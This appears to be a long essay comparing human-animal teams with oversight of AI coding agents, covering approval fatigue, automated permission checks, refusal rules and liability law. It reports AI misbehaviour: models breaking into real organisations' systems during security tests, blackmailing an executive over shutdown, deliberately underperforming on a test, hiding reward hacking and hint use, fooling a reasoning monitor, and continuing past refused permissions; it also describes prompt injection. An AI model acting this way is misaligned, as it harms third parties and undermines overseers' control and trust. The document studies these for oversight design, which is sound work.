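In the billing example, an operator would plan the move and ask the agent for help with individual files. An approver would let the agent do nearly everything but require it to ask before deleting old customer records. An observer would learn about the deletion from the log.

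Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run alone on a narrow task. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to rate risk, with stricter controls at the higher levels.

A rider who lengthens the reins can still take back control. On this scale, though, the user has fewer controls as their workload falls, until an observer can only switch the agent off. Designers can reduce the workload without removing controls. For example, a coding agent could work alone for an hour and still let the developer take over at any moment.

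Approval also doesn't make an action easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. Without a backup, the customer records can't be recovered even if the developer approved the deletion.

### What users do with practice

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Respondents could choose several methods of oversight. About 69% interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52% check the result at the end, 51% set limits in advance and 31% review changes step by step. In addition, 40% said they let the agent run with little monitoring at least some of the time.

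People watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and less closely under pressure. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a program said they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it. These volunteers were describing their own habits, and may have made them sound better than they are.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

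The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. An agent that stops to ask is somewhat like a horse that slows down at a fork. But Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and the study didn't measure how often it failed to ask when it should have.

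### A loosening rein or inattention?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users are loosening the rein as they gain experience. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled in the last months of 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with staff trusting the agent more because it had become more reliable.

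The interruptions have other explanations. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, but users who have switched off approvals can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat even if nobody watched more closely. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

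The evidence about individual approvals points more clearly to inattention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. That rate could be sensible if nearly all requests are harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

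Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they risked less than a developer with real customer records. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been people who click quickly. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it made the default for most individual and team plans that August. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour but wants more outside confirmation of the company's safety results.

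Independent research finds a similar but less extreme problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| | Approve every action | Automated check first | Rules set in advance |
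|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests each person saw | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
| Unrequested actions put to the person that they approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Setting rules in advance spared people fewer decisions than it could have. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They later approved most of the requests. Perhaps they assumed that a request that had passed through their own rules was more likely to be acceptable, though the experiment can't show this. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group with advance rules, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random.

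The automated check passed all seven unrequested actions to the user for a decision, and users still approved nearly half of them. Asking at the right moment is not enough if the user doesn't consider the question.

People caught far more problems in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions instead of technical commands, and they had only a few requests to review, more than a third of which contained problems. A developer who answers hundreds of requests a day, nearly all harmless, is in a worse position to notice a dangerous one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files.

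Reviewers of finished work may become less careful too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From their earliest tenth of reviews to their latest, written comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

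Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. All the agents received updates that year, and the study had no measure of code quality. Researchers can therefore settle the question with an experiment that includes a planted danger, but not with these data.

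Users may pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but developers still seem to supervise better when they review the plan, much as riders and shepherds choose the route and leave most of the steps to the animal. A rider can also feel the horse through the reins, whereas a developer who has switched off approvals and turned to other work learns of a problem only if the agent stops or the developer happens to check.

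### What developers' rules say about refusal

The companies that build these agents publish rules for how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), since revised, says that a model should follow instructions from users and developers unless they fall into specific categories that require it to refuse or give a safer, limited answer. It adds that a model acting as an agent should fill in details the user left open while carefully controlling how its actions affect the outside world.

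Anthropic's constitution, its set of rules for its Claude models, allows a model to decline all or part of a task. The model needn't always give its reasons, but it must make clear that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". It must not secretly do worse work while implying that this is its best. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi says that being open about holding back is a good rule for people too.

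The constitution also tells the model not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, including by shutting it down or retraining it. The model may object, but it may not use deception or sabotage to resist. The Model Spec likewise says that a model should not make avoiding shutdown a goal of its own. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and Anthropic concedes that Claude might not always behave as intended.

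A guide dog may refuse a step but not choose the destination, and an AI agent has roughly the same permission. An agent that declines to delete customer records is refusing one step. If it secretly kept a copy because it thought the developer would regret losing the records, it would be replacing the developer's decision with its own.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. A guide dog refuses mainly to protect its handler, while many of the refusals in developers' rules protect other people from the user, such as when someone asks for help with a violent attack. A model can also explain its refusal in words, which a dog can't, and developers lose some of that advantage when their rules let the model withhold its reasons.

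Users also refuse agents' requests, and it isn't always clear what a refusal covers. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed had turned down several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits. The other route may have been acceptable, depending on what the refusals meant. For example, a user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs the password". Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to let users specify which they mean.

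### How often an automated check is wrong

Developers can also give a separate program the power to refuse. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early two-stage version. A quick first stage flagged anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsidered the flagged actions.

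| | Harmless actions blocked (false refusals) | Dangerous actions allowed (missed refusals) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would catch about 93 of them but also block about 8,500 harmless actions. Both stages together would catch 83 and block about 400 harmless actions, so only about one block in six would be justified. Adding the second stage would spare users about 8,100 needless blocks but let ten more dangerous actions through.

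False refusals do little harm here because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. Missed refusals are harder to judge because the 17% rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

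The check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and the company has since improved it. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is reasonable for someone who will read each request carefully, but the experiment suggests that few people keep doing so for long.

### Agents that should have stopped

These error rates describe a program that watches the agent. Several incidents in 2026 show how agents behaved when they had to decide for themselves whether to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. OpenAI had reported a similar escape from a test environment nine days earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment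 and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, from the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident of its own and published an analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four incidents, a model was told to find hidden information on a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connected. The models ran without the security safeguards of the released products, and each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

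The company considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout the incident, the model described its surroundings as a simulation, and it clearly recognised signs of a real system in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers later showed separate copies of the model what it had seen, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be such signs.

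In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it no longer accepted that explanation for Mythos 5. When researchers replayed one decision with stronger signs that the target was real, the model said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped the original plan. Even then, in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated place to carry it out.

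A limit given to the model as a reminder worked more like a command that quickly wore off than like a guide dog's standing objective. Researchers inserted a message telling the model to leave alone any system that its task didn't name. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it read before acting, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

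The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it took some action against the company's system about 69% of the time. The rate fell to about 23% when the system displayed a notice forbidding access and to zero when the user's instructions forbade it.

An internal research model stopped by itself after recognising the name of a real company. But it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays of that moment, so the original stop was probably luck. Researchers then changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty. It ended the task within four turns in every replay that began when its intended target had disappeared. It did so within ten turns in 40% of replays that began later, when it was already considering whether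 its surroundings were real.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into an outside system. A guide dog can always refuse by standing still, but this model had no working way to stop and report that it was stuck. It could still have waited, so the faulty command doesn't excuse the break-in. But designers can fix a faulty command much more easily than they can fix a model's judgment.

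Anthropic also tested its models in simulated versions of these situations. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. These are the closest figures here to a rate of missed refusals for the agents themselves, but they are hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after their output described the surroundings as simulated, which this time was correct, so nobody can be sure how they would act when the danger is real. The same problem arises with models that behave better when they detect a test.

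All four incidents happened in exercises where the models were told to attack something. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody gives that instruction and other safeguards are running. This seems right for break-ins, but a coding agent can misread evidence in less dramatic ways. For example, it can decide that a live customer database must be a test copy because that would let it finish the job.

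### Should agents disobey more often?

The best reason to want more refusals is that the user often can't see the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) explains that the effects may also never show up in the code the developer later reviews. An agent that has read the script is like the guide dog that sees the car. In the four incidents, nobody stepped in for hours, so the models were the last safeguard.

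The same incidents also support the case against letting agents refuse instructions. Mythos 5 had the evidence it needed and explained it away. A model that can justify continuing despite such evidence might also justify refusing a legitimate instruction, or wrongly conclude that a correction from its developer would do harm. Guide dog schools watch a dog refuse to walk into the same few hazards many times before they trust it, but nobody has a comparable record of an agent's judgment across all the situations it may meet.

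More disobedience would also make faults harder to recognise. If a model is supposed to always obey, any refusal is a sign that something is wrong. If it may refuse on principle, its developer has to work out whether each refusal is good judgment or a defect, and the model's explanation may not help. One monitoring system that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning to look for misbehaviour, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. To avoid this problem, the check in auto mode isn't given the agent's explanations. It would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

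The two sides disagree more about what an agent may do instead of following an instruction than about whether it may stop. If an agent pauses before deleting customer records and explains why, it has prevented the harm, and the developer can still overrule it. An agent that disobeys by moving the records somewhere safer has relied on its own judgment about both the danger and the remedy, and the developer may not find out about either. The evidence so far supports giving agents more freedom to stop, and a working way to leave a task without penalty, but not more freedom to substitute their own plans.

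Stopping can also leave a change half finished, and each stop requires a decision from a person who may already be tired of questions. The calculations in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggest that sending more decisions to such a person can make the outcome less safe, because the person begins to approve everything. In the off-switch game, waiting for a human is the better choice only when that human usually decides well, but most of the paid testers approved the dangerous command. A person may consider a request carefully if the agent stops twice a day for good reasons, but will probably approve it without thinking if the agent stops every few minutes.

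## Differences between animals and AI agents that limit the lessons

A car that could hit a blind handler could also hit the guide dog, but a coding agent loses nothing when it deletes the wrong customer records. Researchers have long disagreed about how much such differences matter. Most of them were writing about robots, and some of their arguments apply differently to AI agents that can read and write.

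### The case for the comparison

Phillips, Ososky and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams*, describe a range of abilities in human-animal teams that could guide robot designers. The best reason to use animals as a guide is that most people know them much better than robots, so they can judge more accurately what an animal can't do, as Lum (2023) explains in *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*. Someone who thinks of a robot as a human colleague may expect too much and soon give up on it.

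Billings, Schaefer and colleagues (2012) compared what makes people trust animals and robots in *Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust*, a paper for the US Army Research Laboratory. People trusted both more when the partner was predictable and the person had training and experience. Trust consisted of knowing how the partner would respond and being confident in one's own reading of its behaviour.

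Billings and colleagues found only 22 relevant works, mostly about pets and riding, and ten of those were purely theoretical. They assumed that factors mentioned only in the research on robots, such as false alarms, probably mattered for animals too. Their review makes the comparison plausible but doesn't show that people come to trust animals and robots in the same way.

Darling argues in *The New Breed* (2022; first published 2021) that when people compare robots to humans, they assume robots will inevitably replace human workers and overlook other ways to design and use robots. Animals also sense, decide and learn, but people have mostly used them to do things people couldn't do alone, such as sending messages by pigeon. Darling doesn't claim that robots and animals are the same, and writes that a robot suffers no more than a kitchen blender.

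*Springdrift* (2026) applies this idea to agents built on language models. It proposes an "Artificial Retainer" that knows one field well, remembers its work and serves a particular person within set limits. The retainer isn't meant as a step towards general intelligence, just as a guide dog isn't a step towards a replacement human.

Darling's argument fits a pigeon better than a coding agent, which does much of the same work as the developer who supervises it. In Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), Darling said that robots mostly can't do what a human worker does. That was a reasonable description of robots at the time, but not of today's coding agents. The comparison with animals may still help people decide how to supervise an agent, but it gives them less reason to expect agents to only supplement human work.

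### The case against it

According to a summary by the University of Bergen, Johnson and Verdicchio argue in their 2018 paper *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* that animals are a poor guide to robots' moral status because animals suffer and robots don't. They accept that people can train both, become attached to both, and be helped or harmed by both.

Johnson and Verdicchio's argument about responsibility matters more for supervision. An owner trains an animal that nobody designed, whereas a manufacturer creates the robot itself. Johnson and Verdicchio would therefore hold manufacturers liable for selling a somewhat unpredictable product. Comparing a robot to a horse could make a design fault seem like part of the robot's nature.

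The philosopher John Danaher disputes the contrast in *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). People have bred domestic animals for many generations, so these animals aren't simply natural. Engineers also don't fully understand the robots they build, although Johnson and Verdicchio say people have complete knowledge of a robot's circuits. Danaher's objection is even stronger for AI agents, because developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line. But Johnson and Verdicchio's conclusion doesn't depend on complete knowledge. Developers choose how to train and test a model, which is a good reason to hold them responsible even if they can't predict everything the model will do.

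Danaher also points out that people could control animals much more tightly than they do. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. Nobody requires horse owners to use such a device, and Danaher thinks the main reason is that it would be cruel. So riders have limited control over horses partly because of what people think they owe animals. If AI models can't suffer, developers can inspect and alter them in ways that would be cruel to an animal.

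### Shared danger

A calm horse avoids a drop to protect itself, which also protects the rider. A column in Innovation Origins exaggerates this with the claim that a horse will never run into a tree or an abyss, even if its rider tries to make it.

An AI agent has no body to protect. If it deletes customer records, the company and its customers bear the loss, so the agent will avoid the deletion only if its training or instructions lead it to. This weakens the lesson from intelligent disobedience. A guide dog puts itself at risk too when it steps off the kerb, which gives the handler some reason to think the road is clear, but an agent's willingness to continue provides no such evidence.

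Still, shared danger explains only part of what guide dogs do, since schools have to teach them to stop for cars. Billings and colleagues add that an animal's instinct for self-preservation can override its training, as when a frightened horse bolts.

Giving an AI agent something to lose wouldn't necessarily make it safer. A model that tried to protect itself might resist being shut down, which wouldn't protect customer records.

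### Abilities that change within months

Guide dog trainers can still learn from Humphrey's lectures from the 1930s, because dogs have hardly changed since then. AI agents change much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours.

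At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year and would grow about a hundredfold in the two years it takes to train a guide dog in New Zealand.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. At METR's rate, that is only about four months of progress. More skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time, and the analysis couldn't rule this out.

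These changes weaken the lesson about testing before sharing control. After a dog and handler pass their joint test, the result stays useful for months, and the handler gets to know the dog better over time. With an AI agent, test results and experience become less reliable whenever the model changes. A developer who learned in March that a coding agent always asks before deleting records may still rely on this in July, after an update has changed how often it asks. METR's measure also doesn't show whether an agent that can do longer tasks has become better at knowing when to stop.

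A dog's narrow abilities also limit the harm it can do, although it can still lead its handler into a road. An AI agent may be able to send email, spend money and change a database within the same hour. Because an agent doesn't have a dog's natural limits, its designers have to restrict what it can do by setting permissions.

### Speed and copies

A shepherd who sees a dog run wide has a few seconds to whistle, and a rider can keep a loose rein because she can feel a problem developing and shorten the reins in time. The user of a fast AI agent often can't intervene in time. An agent that takes one action every two seconds takes 150 in five minutes, and any one of them could delete a database. The protection therefore has to be in place before the agent starts. For example, the system could delay permanent deletions or keep a backup.

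A shepherd also knows which dog to stop, but a person supervising AI agents may not know which agent to stop. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, merge and disappear. They imagine a person in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one decided to use that connection.

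The scenario is fictional, but agents already work in groups. Arbel and colleagues cite the developer of Kimi K2.5, which says its model can direct up to 100 sub-agents. A stop command is a useful safeguard only if it reaches all of them. A handler who runs two dogs in a sheepdog trial teaches each dog its own whistles and can see both, but a user may not know how many agents are running.

Copies of an AI model also share its faults. A guide dog that fails to notice electric cars endangers one handler, but a similar fault in a popular model affects all its users at once.

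### Instructions from strangers

An AI agent reads web pages, emails and files to do its work, and a stranger may have hidden instructions in any of them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In 2025, Aim Security showed that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the general problem is harder to solve. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each, and most failed more than 90% of the time.

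A guide dog's judgment helps its handler because the dog acts on what it sees. Strangers can distract the dog with food, but they can't redirect it with written instructions. An AI agent that acts on what it reads may follow instructions written by someone other than its user.

False text in the files an AI agent reads can mislead it, which makes it riskier to let the agent refuse commands based on its own evidence. A false note could describe customer records as test data, leading the agent to delete them when it should have refused. Another could describe a harmless update as a danger to hospital patients, leading the agent to refuse an instruction it should have followed. The agent needs to treat such text as a claim to check, and its user needs to know where the claim came from.

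### Agents that mislead the people overseeing them

A guide dog may lead its handler to a butcher's shop, but it can't make up a reason for going there. An AI agent can work out what its overseer believes and use that knowledge. Arbel and colleagues mention experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, in which models controlled the email account of a fictional company. The models found messages showing that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many threatened to reveal the affair, and Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 96% of runs.

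Other tests in 2025 found behaviour closer to deception than blackmail is. OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the o3 model a chemistry test and told it in a document that a high score would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model planned to get some answers wrong on purpose. In another study, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

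The researchers designed some of these situations to give a model a reason to misbehave, and developers have since replaced the models. The experiments therefore show that models can mislead people, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

These differences weaken the lesson that a handler can learn to trust a partner by working with it. A rider can feel a horse's back stiffen, which the horse probably isn't controlling, but an AI agent's reassuring message could be deceptive. A long record of good behaviour is also less convincing if the agent had detected that someone was checking.

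### Where AI agents have the advantage

Lum argues for the animal comparison partly on the premise that neither animals nor robots can use natural language. AI agents now can, which often helps. For example, a coding agent can explain that a test is failing because 40 customer records have no billing address.

The explanation may be incomplete, however. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Users should therefore compare an agent's explanation with a record of what it did. The system can log every command automatically, preferably where the agent can't edit the log. A developer can also look at the file the agent had just read.

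Developers can also test an agent far more often than a school can test a dog. If a dog refuses to walk in front of a car in all 30 of 30 independent staged tests, the school can be 95% confident only that the dog's true failure rate is below about 10%. If an agent passes all 3,000 of 3,000 such tests, developers can be equally confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. Developers can also start each test with an identical copy of the agent, whereas the dog may learn from each test. These failure rates apply only to situations like those in the tests, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

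Tests of one copy of an AI agent are also good evidence about other copies that use the same model, instructions and tools, whereas one dog's results reveal little about the next dog. When developers correct a fault, they can correct it in every copy.

### Who is responsible for the harm?

Some of the oldest surviving laws deal with dangerous animals. Under the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian owed nothing if his ox unexpectedly gored someone in the street. But if officials had warned him that the ox was dangerous and he hadn't restrained it, he had to pay.

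Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, a keeper is someone who owns an animal or has it in their possession, which can include a person riding a borrowed horse. The keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is generally liable for the harm it does even if they took every precaution. The keeper of an ordinary domestic animal can also be liable without being careless if they knew of the trait that led to the harm. In 2003, the House of Lords applied this rule to horses that had panicked, escaped from their field and collided with a car. The keepers had to pay although they had not been negligent.

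*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting the Act so that a person who releases an AI agent known to be dangerous is liable for the harm that follows. It acknowledges that this is difficult to apply to agents that have never behaved dangerously, because their users would have had no warning. The Act's treatment of species offers a partial answer, since a tiger's keeper can't escape liability by saying that the tiger had always been gentle. Lawmakers could similarly classify AI models by their test results, instead of waiting for each copy to cause harm. But they would have to update the classifications every few months and consider what each agent has permission to do.

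The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic covers vehicles and animals in one rule. Its definition of a driver includes people who guide animals on a road, and every driver must at all times "be able to control his vehicle or to guide his animals". The weaker requirement to guide suits a horse, which places its own feet. The Innovation Origins column explains that a rider whose horse runs into a china shop can't blame the farm that bred it.

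This rule only partly fits users of AI agents. Users choose the task and permissions, so they should answer for those choices. But they can't guide an agent that acts too quickly to follow or has no working stop button. In the Science Friday interview, Darling warned against blaming a driver who must watch the road constantly while the machine does 99% of the work.

The rule suits developers even less well, because it places no duty on the breeder. A breeder who sells a horse has no further control over it, but an AI developer often still runs and updates the model and can withdraw it. The Convention has changed for automated vehicles. Since 2022, an automated driving system has been able to meet the requirement for a driver if it complies with technical regulations and national law. This shifts attention from the person in the seat to the people who build and approve the system.

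The law on human agents, such as employees who act for a company, can help divide responsibility. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that under this law, a person can be liable for how they selected, trained and supervised an agent, and suggests similar duties for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Responsibility for harm caused by the coding agent could then depend on who was best able to prevent it.

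| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The user gave the agent access to live customer records without a backup | The user |
| An update made the agent stop asking before it deleted records | The developer |
| The stop button worked on the main agent but not on its copies | The developer |
| The agent followed a stranger's instruction hidden in a file | The stranger; also the developer, or a user who ignored a warning |

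Darling's proposals would support such a division. In their review of *The New Breed*, Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge (2023) list her proposals, which include licences for owners or operators, disclosure of risks, and compulsory training. Most of these duties fall on producers or owners, and none fall on the robot.

Others would make the AI system itself liable. In 2016, a committee of the European Parliament suggested a legal status that would make robots liable, according to InsideHook, but the idea was not adopted. Darling compares such proposals to the medieval courts that tried pigs and gave them defence lawyers.

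Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties for humans aren't enough when users can't fully control their agents. They propose a kind of company that humans own and AI agents run, with a digital certificate to identify each of the company's actions. If the agents caused harm, the company would lose money the agents needed for their goals, which should make them more careful.

The certificate would help investigators find a responsible person, much as a microchip links a stray dog to its keeper. The financial incentive is less certain to work, because it assumes the agents have stable goals and respond sensibly to the threat of losing money. A company with few assets also couldn't compensate the victims of a large accident, so the law would still need to make its owners or the model's developer pay or carry insurance.
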